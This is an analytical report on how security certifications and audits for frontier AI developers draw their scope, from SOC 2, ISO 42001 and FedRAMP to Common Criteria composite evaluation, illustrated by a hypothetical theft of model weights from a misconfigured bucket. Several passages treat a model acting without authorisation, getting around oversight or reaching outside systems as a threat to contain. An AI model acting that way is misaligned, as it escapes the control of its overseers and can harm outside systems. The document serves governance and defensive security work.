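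A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls behind a service. The accountant judges them against the same five categories that EY chose from at Apple. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls as of a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

The small print on ISO certificates states what they don't cover. The auditing firm A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), issued to the education-software company Anthology, states that certification shall "in no way imply that the organization's products, processes or services" are certified. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024), published by Google, says that the auditor works from samples and that the result is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

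Developers sometimes describe a certification of their management system as a certification of their products. On its *Trust Portal*, OpenAI tells customers, "Our products are also ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, and 27701 certified." Further down the same page, it correctly describes the certificate as documenting an information security management system for three of its services.

Two companies with very different safeguards could both be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that sounds closest to what a frontier developer would need, because it "does not mandate specific AI controls" (Google Cloud, *ISO/IEC 42001*). Anthropic (2025) announced its own certification as independent validation of a framework that includes rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended. An auditor of a management system checks that Anthropic has a testing process and follows it, which is worth knowing,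 but does not test Claude.

### What falls inside the published scopes

The table gives the scopes that four companies have published for their certificates and reports.

| Company | Certificate or report | Published scope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | The API and ChatGPT business product services |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701 (privacy) | Management systems supporting the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu |
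| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Consumer and business AI products and models, in its role as AI producer and AI provider |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 | Listed for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API |
| Google | ISO/IEC 42001 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Amazon Web Services | ISO/IEC 42001 | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |

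The OpenAI rows come from OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the Anthropic row from an Anthropic help page, and the last row from AWS, which names its four services most precisely. None of the six scopes mentions research, training runs or the use of models by the company's own staff.

OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 scope is the one that could plausibly cover training, because it includes models as well as products, and in ISO's vocabulary an AI producer designs and develops AI systems. Staff use is harder to fit in, because a research model used only inside the company is neither a consumer product nor a business one. Even if the scope does cover training, the certificate shows only that OpenAI has a process for managing its risks.

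For Anthropic, the best public evidence comes from a customer, the Texas Department of Information Resources. Its *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) describes Claude as running in Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". A production environment is where a company serves its customers, so on a plain reading, separate training and research clusters are outside the assessment. The document's only mention of training is that Anthropic doesn't train on customers' data by default.

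According to OpenAI, its latest SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. That period includes the early warnings of April and May 2026, which preceded the Hugging Face break-in. The auditor could still have found every control effective, because the warnings came from research systems and the report's scope lists customer services. Outsiders can't check whether the auditor looked at anything shared by the research systems and customer services, since only users with an account on OpenAI's portal can read the report.

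Customers have to look up which frameworks cover their product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists six enterprise offerings as covered by all three frameworks it tracks, and two others, ChatGPT Business and a platform for voice and chat agents, as covered by only two. The security page lists only three services for ISO/IEC 27001, so one of the pages is probably out of date. Personal ChatGPT subscriptions don't appear in the compliance list.

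Public registries omit most of this detail. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42001 beside the company's full legal name without giving a scope, so a reader could easily conclude that an auditor had examined Anthropic as a whole. OpenAI's security page has a similar problem. OpenAI tells customers there that the same registry has "evaluated" its business services, but the badge on the page reads "Self-Assessment".

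In the developers' defence, business customers want to know whether the service will keep their data safe, and these certificates address that. A bank choosing a chatbot has good reason to care about the production environment and little reason to pay for an audit of a research cluster. The certificates are misleading only when someone uses them to judge something else.

### The unit that lawmakers have chosen

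Lawmakers also have to decide what to regulate, and most have chosen a combination of targets. Typically, the duties apply once a model is powerful enough, and its developer must meet them by writing and following a safety framework.

The European Union's AI Act starts from the model, placing its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply. A signatory writes a safety and security framework for the company and then a report on each such model. It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure throughout the model's life and state which attackers this protection is meant to stop, including insiders. The regulator's target is therefore the model together with the framework its developer applies to it. This includes the weights, as something the developer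 must protect, but excludes parts of the company unrelated to the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more weight on the framework. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework. It must cover how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties" and how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The published certificate scopes mention neither subject.

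In Common Criteria terms, the California law is limited because it doesn't require an outside audit and lets the developer decide most of what its framework promises, much as it would write its own security target. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face probably falls well below the threshold.

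New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), follows much the same pattern, so it also targets the developer's own framework. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. A yearly cycle suits a company better than a model, which its developer may replace within months. How much the audits reveal will depend on the standard auditors use. If they use the company's own framework, they can object when the company fails to follow it, but not when the framework leaves out a commitment it should contain.

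The White House accord of September 2026 targets the company itself. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories include Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, so a target defined by a frontier model would have suited it poorly. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

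Of all these initiatives, the European Commission's January 2026 proposal to revise the EU Cybersecurity Act comes closest to certifying a whole organisation. EU schemes currently certify technology products, services and processes, and managed security services. If it becomes law, the revision would also let organisations certify their "cyber posture", their overall state of security. Somebody would still have to write a scheme, and one designed for ordinary companies would probably cover theft of model weights much better than harmful use or a model's own actions.

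### Proposals for auditing the company

Researchers have proposed stronger versions of these company-level checks. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report published after the one on securing weights, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that successful systems share four elements: an organisation with the authority and expertise to run them, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Systems with a weak element had less compliance and more security gaps.

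Current arrangements for AI developers look lopsided by this measure. ISO/IEC 42001 has auditors but lets the company choose its controls. California can penalise a company for ignoring its own framework, but relies heavily on the company's account of what it did. The White House accord provides for an external auditor but is not legally enforceable.

Mitch and colleagues sketch three regimes that would cover AI developers as companies:

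| Regime | Who runs it | How it checks developers | Security the researchers expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Department of Commerce | Audits, inspections, quarterly risk reports, government penetration tests, whistleblowers | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of the government's cloud-approval programme | Periodic outside audits, regular vulnerability scans, incident reports | Medium |
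| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Periodic outside audits, regular vulnerability scans, incident reports | Medium-low |

The mandatory regime is the only one in which government testers would attack the developer's systems, and the only one in which the researchers aim for protection against nation states. It would also cost the industry the most. The two voluntary regimes have the same weakness as Common Criteria. A developer that dislikes the requirements can choose not to take part, and the people running the regime may weaken the requirements to attract it. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, based on case studies, interviews and earlier literature. Nobody has tried any of these regimes on an AI developer.

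The mandatory regime and the industry certification both start by registering a model and then audit its developer. Using both the model and the developer as units is sensible because registration lets the authorities identify which companies to audit, and the audit can then cover the weights wherever the company keeps them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Common Criteria's assurance levels have no equivalent of the top level. Common Criteria evaluators search for hidden flaws in the product, but they depend heavily on the developer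 for documents and access, which would give a company many chances to mislead them.

### Breadth against depth

The main advantage of drawing the boundary around the whole company is that evaluators have to assume much less. An evaluation of the vault alone could cover only about a third of the routes RAND lists for stealing weights. An audit of the whole company could cover nearly all of them, including bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, because the company is responsible for vetting staff and limiting their access.

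Evaluating the whole developer could also find organisational mistakes that a product laboratory would have no reason to look for. An auditor with access to the whole company could ask who may switch off the bioweapon classifiers, and who confirms that a contractor's test environment is offline. These questions are easy to ask, and the answers might have prevented more trouble in 2026 than another month of testing any single component.

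However, a company can't be an evaluated configuration, because it hires staff, rents machines and trains models every week. The Texas certificate for "Anthropic: Claude" runs from April 2026 to April 2029 and names no model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 two months after Texas issued the certificate.

Management-system auditors handle change by certifying the company's process for dealing with it and returning for follow-up audits. AWS had its first follow-up audit a year after it received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Similarly, the Common Criteria guidance on sites has the evaluator check whether a site has a process for labelling versions properly when there is no finished product whose label could be checked. This is a reasonable solution, but it changes what a pass means, because a company can follow a good process for approving changes and still approve a bad one.

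The other obstacle is the amount of work. NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute. If a developer ran fifty systems of that size, reviewing them all at the same rate would take 5,000 person-days, or more than 20 years of work for one person. It would be hard to find a team large enough to finish in a few months, and hard to give that team access safely.

Auditors therefore take samples. Sampling works well for a control that people apply the same way many times, such as the approval of access requests. If 10% of the approvals lack a signature, an auditor who examines 40 of them will almost certainly notice. Sampling works badly for a single unusual weakness, which an attacker or the model only has to find once. If one of a thousand internal services lets sandboxed models reach the Internet, an auditor who examines 25 services chosen at random has a 2.5% chance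 of picking that one.

Better auditors would start with the services that many sandboxes share, as a penetration tester would. This would improve the odds considerably over choosing at random. But it requires people who understand AI infrastructure, and an audit built around documents and interviews might not include any.

Even the whole company is too small a boundary for some risks. Irregular's test environment belonged to another firm. The cloud companies that sell a developer's models have their own administrators, and the developer would have to rely on those companies' audit reports, as Apple does for its rented data centres. A boundary that included all these suppliers would be too broad in Patel's sense, because the developer couldn't produce the evidence.

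### How the company boundary scores

The table scores the certificates that developers hold today and a hypothetical annual audit. In the audit, outside testers check a developer against a framework that covers exactly the subjects California requires.

| Test threat | Certificates held today | Company-wide audit against a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by an outsider | Unmentioned in the published scopes, though general access controls may protect the copies that serve customers | Partly claimed, partly assumed: the framework covers unreleased weights, and cloud companies protect their own premises |
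| Copying by an insider | Unmentioned, with the same qualification | Partly claimed, partly assumed: the framework covers the developer's staff, and suppliers vet theirs |
| Copying of capabilities through normal access | Unmentioned | Unmentioned: California's list is about catastrophic harm and stolen weights |
| Harmful use by a customer | Unmentioned: ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process for AI risks but no particular safeguard | Partly claimed, partly unmentioned: only catastrophic misuse has to be covered |
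| Unauthorised action by the model itself | Unmentioned | Partly claimed, partly unmentioned: smaller break-ins fall below the threshold |

The hypothetical audit's claims cover at least part of four threats, more than under any of the smaller boundaries, but each claim rests on less thorough checks. Under the training boundary, a laboratory would attack the sandboxes itself, while a company-wide auditor with a few weeks might only confirm that the developer had done so and read the results. A developer could fill the distillation row by adding a paragraph to its framework, but an auditor would then need to test whether the account controls catch a patient customer with thousands of accounts.

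## Joining partial certificates and fixing the boundary in advance

An audit of a whole company can examine the gaps between its systems, but it can't test every system closely. A developer could instead collect several narrow certificates, each based on close testing, and join them. Or someone other than the developer could draw the boundary before the evaluation starts.

### Certifying one layer on top of another

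Makers of bank cards already join certificates. A chip company has its chip certified, and a software company writes the payment program that runs on it. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board (CCMB) warns in *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 5* (CCMB, 2022) that building on a certified base gives no formal assurance about how the two parts interact.

Suppose a flash of light can make a chip skip an instruction, so the chip's guidance for programmers is to compare every PIN twice. The chip passes its evaluation with that guidance. A programmer who compares the PIN only once then builds an insecure card on a certified chip.

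Composite evaluation is meant to catch this. The laboratory treats the chip and the program as one target of evaluation but reuses the results for the chip. In Part 5, a package of assurance requirements called COMP gives the evaluator five extra tasks:

- compare the security targets of the chip and the finished card for contradictions
- check that the program follows the chip's guidance
- confirm that the right versions of both parts went into the card
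- test the finished card
- search the finished card for exploitable weaknesses

The assurance level then applies to the whole card.

CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 1* (2022) sets out what the card's evaluator may reuse. The main document is a shortened version of the chip evaluator's confidential report. It lists the attacks the chip's evaluator considered, the penetration test results and the settings that matter for security. It must give enough detail for the card's evaluator to repeat any attack that the program has to help stop.

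European certification bodies add their own rules in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024). The company that writes the program gets the chip's security target and guidance but not the shortened report. That report can't be more than 18 months old when the card's evaluator submits the results, and if the product has several layers, the limit applies to the oldest report. The chip's assurance level should normally be at least as high as the card's. The EU's Common Criteria scheme has its own version of this document, ENISA's *Composite product evaluation and certification for CC:2022* (2025).

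The most useful rule for an AI developer comes from CCMB. In a composite evaluation, a program can rely on a chip function only if that function was inside the chip's own target, so that an evaluator has already examined how the chip performs it. By contrast, the developer of the login product could leave the password check to any directory.

A frontier developer could build its serving stack this way, with a certified processor at the bottom and the serving software on top. Memory protection, which NIAP's application profile leaves to a trusted platform, would then be evaluated. This would require the processor's manufacturer to include memory protection in its own target and agree to release the shortened report.

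CCMB also offers a lighter method for joining two certified products when the maker of the base product shares less information. It covers only attackers of up to "Enhanced-Basic" ability, because the evaluator sees too little of the design to assess resistance to stronger ones. That is a low standard for protecting a file that state hacking groups may want.

### Three certificates and a storage bucket

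Suppose a developer holds three certificates, for its key store, its serving stack and its misuse classifiers. An engineer wants to try a compressed version of a new checkpoint. Her script gets the key through an approved account, decrypts the checkpoint and puts it in a cloud storage folder where the compression machines can fetch it. The folder's settings let every contractor read it. An intruder with a contractor's stolen password copies the checkpoint.

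None of the three targets includes the bucket. The table lists what each security target assumes and whether another of the developer's certificates meets the assumption.

| Certificate | Assumption | Does another certificate meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Key store | Machines that receive the decrypted weights keep them secret | Partly: the serving stack's certificate covers the serving machines, but not the compression machines |
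| Key store | Every other copy of the weights has equivalent protection | No |
| Key store | Staff who can approve the release of a key are trustworthy | No |
| Serving stack | The key store gives the key only to approved accounts | Yes, the key store's |
| Serving stack | Nobody has altered the weights file | Yes, the key store's, which checks the file's hash |
| Serving stack | Staff who approve new software are trustworthy | No |
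| Classifiers | Every customer's request passes through the classifier | Yes, the serving stack's, if it claims this |
| Classifiers | The probe reads the internal numbers of the right model | Yes, the serving stack's, if it claims this |
| Classifiers | Nobody runs the model outside the service | No |

The certificates meet four of the nine assumptions and part of a fifth. Of the remaining assumptions, two concern staff and the others concern copies of the weights. The bucket violates all the assumptions about copies. The intruder can run the checkpoint without the classifier, even though all three products work as their evaluators found.

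Making the table takes an afternoon and needs no new testing, so a buyer or a regulator could reasonably ask for one. It would have shown that nobody was responsible for other copies of the weights, though not that the bucket existed.

The rows marked "yes" also need care. If the developer later drops the hash from the key store's certificate, the row on altered weights becomes a "no", and nobody is required to tell the serving stack's evaluator. The match also fails if the key store in use is a later version than the certified one, or if its evaluator assumed a weaker attacker than the serving stack's evaluator did.

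Composite evaluation can't join these three certificates. It works only for layers, where the upper part uses the lower part and never the reverse. Here the serving machines rely on the key store to release keys correctly, and the key store relies on the serving machines to keep the weights secret. The standard has no method for evaluating a two-way connection like this one or the one between the login product and its directory. It also has no method for embedded parts, where one part can influence another through unintended channels. A probe that reads the guarded model's internal numbers is probably an embedded part.

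The developer could put all three products inside one boundary and have them evaluated together. An evaluator could then test the connections between them, but the bucket would still be outside the boundary unless somebody thought to include it.

### Fixing the boundary for a whole category

A protection profile takes most of this decision away from the developer. Its authors draw the boundary for every product in the category, and they choose how closely each security target has to follow the profile. CCMB allows three kinds of conformance:

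- **Exact.** The security target has the same threats, assumptions, objectives and requirements as the profile. The developer fills in blanks and chooses among the options the profile offers.
- **Strict.** The security target contains everything in the profile, and the developer may add threats and requirements.
- **Demonstrable.** The developer may word things differently but has to show that the result is equivalent or more demanding.

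Exact conformance prevents the most direct kinds of narrowing. A developer can't drop a requirement or move it to the operational environment. It can add detail to a requirement but can't weaken it. CCMB doesn't recognise partial conformance, so a product that misses one mandatory requirement doesn't conform at all.

As NIAP's application profile showed, exact conformance also stops a developer from claiming more than the profile. Under strict conformance, a developer may turn an assumption into a tested claim, for example by bringing the other copies of the weights inside the target, but may not add an assumption that replaces something the profile requires the target to do. Strict conformance looks like the better choice for a new field, because a first profile for AI systems will almost certainly omit something. However, it makes certificates harder to compare, since two products can conform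 to the same profile and claim different things.

A profile's tests can be detailed, as the rules for network devices such as routers show. ND iTC (2025), the international technical community for these devices, publishes the tests for its profile. If an evaluator can't complete one of them, the product normally fails, and any exception needs the certification body's agreement. When a device has several connected parts, the evaluator has to test every part that carries out a requirement. If an event involves two parts, such as one failing to set up a secure connection to the other, both have to record it.

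A similar rule for AI systems might have revealed the bucket. The key store would have recorded that it released a key, but no serving machine would have recorded receiving the weights. Anyone who compared the two logs would have had a reason to ask where the checkpoint went.

Before any of this can happen, people have to agree on the category. This was fairly easy for network devices, because buyers already knew what a router was. The community published its first draft of the tests in September 2014 and released version 1.0 less than six months later. It has revised them since, reaching version 4.0 in November 2025.

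Frontier AI systems don't yet have such clear limits. Whoever writes a profile would have to decide whether a chatbot belongs in the same category as an agent that runs code on a customer's machines, and whether to require a misuse classifier. If the profile required one, a service like Mythos 5.1, which relaxes some classifiers for vetted customers, might not conform. Developers would presumably help write the profile, as industry does for network devices, and each would have reason to prefer a category that fits what it already sells.

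Patel describes products that don't fit their chosen profile. Some are programs that depend on a host computer, but the profile assumes a self-contained appliance, and rewording the security target can't fix the mismatch. Others lack a mandatory feature, so the evaluation waits for a new release or the vendor gives up. Patel blames vendors who choose a profile for market access before checking whether their product can meet it.

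Modules could make agreement easier. CCMB lets authors put features that only some products have, such as Bluetooth, into a separate module that evaluators use with a base profile. An AI profile could have a base for storing and serving the weights, with modules for classifiers and for models that use tools. But if the modules were optional, a developer could certify the base without the tool-use module, and would again partly choose its own boundary.

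Exact conformance is also hard to combine with composite evaluation. The Joint Interpretation Library requires a developer to claim the COMP package in the security target, but CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) forbids a security target that claims exact conformance from claiming any package. A profile's writers could perhaps put the five extra tasks in the profile itself, but a developer can't combine the two remedies on its own.

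### A minimum scope set from outside

A rule can also set a minimum boundary without describing the product. FedRAMP, the US federal programme that certifies cloud services for government agencies, released new rules in June 2026. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include every resource that is likely to handle federal customer data, or likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Together, these resources are the service that the assessor examines.

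The word "resource" is broad. FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard*, the 2025 proposal that led to the rule, used a legal definition that includes staff and equipment as well as information technology, and applied it to everything from a provider's policies to its code. The Common Criteria, by contrast, has no criteria for staff vetting, so two rows about staff remained unmet in the table of three certificates.

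The provider also has to document how information flows through the service. If it uses a third-party product that could affect federal data, it must explain how and why it uses the product and what it does to limit the risk. It may add material about anything outside the service, but must label it clearly and keep it separate. This last rule would have helped readers of MindSpore's announcement, which put certified and uncertified abilities in one list.

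Since 2 November 2026, FedRAMP's public catalogue has also shown the third-party resources within each service's scope. FedRAMP (2026) says the list separates certified resources from uncertified ones and shows how the service uses each. The list is close to a public version of the table of assumptions. It would not have revealed the mistake with the bucket, though, because the mistake was in the developer's own settings and the cloud company's storage service could well be certified.

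The rules are already mandatory for new applicants on FedRAMP's newer certification path, 20x. From 1 January 2027 they also apply to new applicants on the older path, Rev5. Services already certified have until their first independent assessment after that date to comply. Frontier developers have some experience of the programme, since FedRAMP added ChatGPT to its list of priority AI services in September 2025.

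FedRAMP's rule protects the customer's data and not the model, so a frontier developer couldn't simply adopt it. A serving machine is in scope because it handles an agency's questions. Stealing a checkpoint from a bucket wouldn't reveal any agency data. The bucket might still be in scope if the compressed model were later going to answer an agency's questions, since an intruder who altered the file could alter the answers. It would be out of scope if the engineer were only running an experiment.

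FedRAMP also excludes software that a provider delivers for agencies to install on their own systems, unless the provider and agency share responsibility for running it. So a model that an agency downloaded and ran by itself would probably be out of scope.

The test could be rewritten with the weights as the asset:

> The target shall include at least every resource that is likely to handle the weights or to affect who can copy, change or run them.

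The bucket meets the first condition as soon as the script puts the checkpoint there. The contractors' accounts and the people who approve key releases meet the second. An evaluator could check the scope by following the checkpoint from training to retirement and asking at each step where it goes next. This would work even if the developer didn't think of the bucket as part of a product.

The weak point is the developer's inventory. FedRAMP lets the provider determine the scope under its rules, and an AI developer would have to do the same because nobody else knows where the copies are. A developer can honestly report a list it believes is complete and still be wrong, as happened with OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint. An evaluator could search the cloud accounts for very large files, but would need much more access than a Common Criteria laboratory usually gets.

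The rule also covers only the theft and alteration of weights. To cover unauthorised action by the model, the target would have to protect every system the model could reach. A model with Internet access could reach a nearly endless number of systems. The developer could reduce that number by cutting off access, so a rule that covered unauthorised action would give developers a reason to contain their models.

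### The standard's own review of the target

The people who maintain the standard are reconsidering what a target can be. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026) describes preliminary work item 25543, a study of cases that do not, or might not, fit the idea of an IT product on the customer's premises. These include cloud services, AI and soft processors (processor designs that customers load onto programmable chips). The study will compare such cases with the present concept and suggest ways to close the gaps, possibly by redefining the target of evaluation and widening the definition of an IT product.

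In March 2026 the working group extended the study by six months without changing its scope, and announced a call for contributions. It planned to meet next in September or October. The study could affect the next revision of the standard, but the fifth edition of Part 1 came out only in May 2026, so any new definition is probably years away.

The Common Criteria Users Forum, whose members include many protection profile authors, has said very little about the item. Its *Liaison Statement* (2026), dated 5 March, lists 25543 among the projects the forum had reviewed but contains no opinion on it. The forum was more concerned with the errata to the 2022 edition, which run to 263 pages and make that edition hard to apply. Six days later, the working group replied that contributions from the forum's members would be "extremely useful".

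The forum listed nine technical communities, including those for databases, printers and USB devices. None deals with AI, although the forum planned to discuss a possible AI community at its April workshop. Without one, nobody in the forum is responsible for deciding what category a frontier AI system belongs to.

A wider definition would help developers that want to certify a hosted model but have trouble fitting it into the present rules. It wouldn't oblige anyone to choose a wide boundary. Unless the working group also limits what developers may leave out, the new definition would mainly let them certify more kinds of things with narrow boundaries.

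### The case against wide mandatory boundaries

The strongest objection to a wide mandatory boundary is that developers can't get the evidence. Patel's example of randomness applies to physical devices too, because the source of randomness is often inside a chip whose supplier won't document it. A single security target may depend on two or three such suppliers. If the boundary includes all their components and the evaluator must complete every test, one supplier's refusal can stop the whole evaluation.

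Delay is also a serious problem. Suppose every component of a service changes four times a year. A target with two components would then change eight times a year, and one with thirty would change 120 times, or about once every three days. Each security fix would again force a choice between keeping a known flaw and running an uncertified version.

A wide boundary also costs more, and some of the money goes to parts that hardly matter. FedRAMP says its rules aim partly to keep boundaries narrow enough to avoid reviewing components that don't affect security. An earlier version of the rules, the *Minimum Assessment Scope*, let providers on the older path use the new scope instead of the traditional boundary from January 2026. This move towards smaller boundaries is fairly good evidence that size alone isn't worth paying for. If a developer had to certify its payroll system and website along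 with the weights, the evaluators would have less time for the bucket.

These objections are convincing against a rule to include everything, but weaker against a rule that follows one asset, the weights, because most of a company's systems never touch them. CCMB also allows an evaluator to apply one assurance level to the whole target and stricter requirements to selected parts. A single certificate could therefore cover a close examination of the developer's key store and a lighter one of the rest of the weights' route.

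Patel advises vendors to draw the boundary before they sign a contract and to include only what they can produce evidence for. This avoids stalled evaluations, but it leaves out whatever nobody can document, and those parts may attract attackers most. FedRAMP takes a middle position on third-party products, in which the provider doesn't have to obtain another company's design documents but must name the product and explain how the provider limits the risk.

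This compromise would probably have been enough for the bucket. The developer couldn't give an evaluator the design of the cloud company's storage service, so it would have listed the service as a third-party resource. But it controlled the script, the contractors' accounts and the setting that let every contractor read the bucket, and could have produced evidence for all three in a day.
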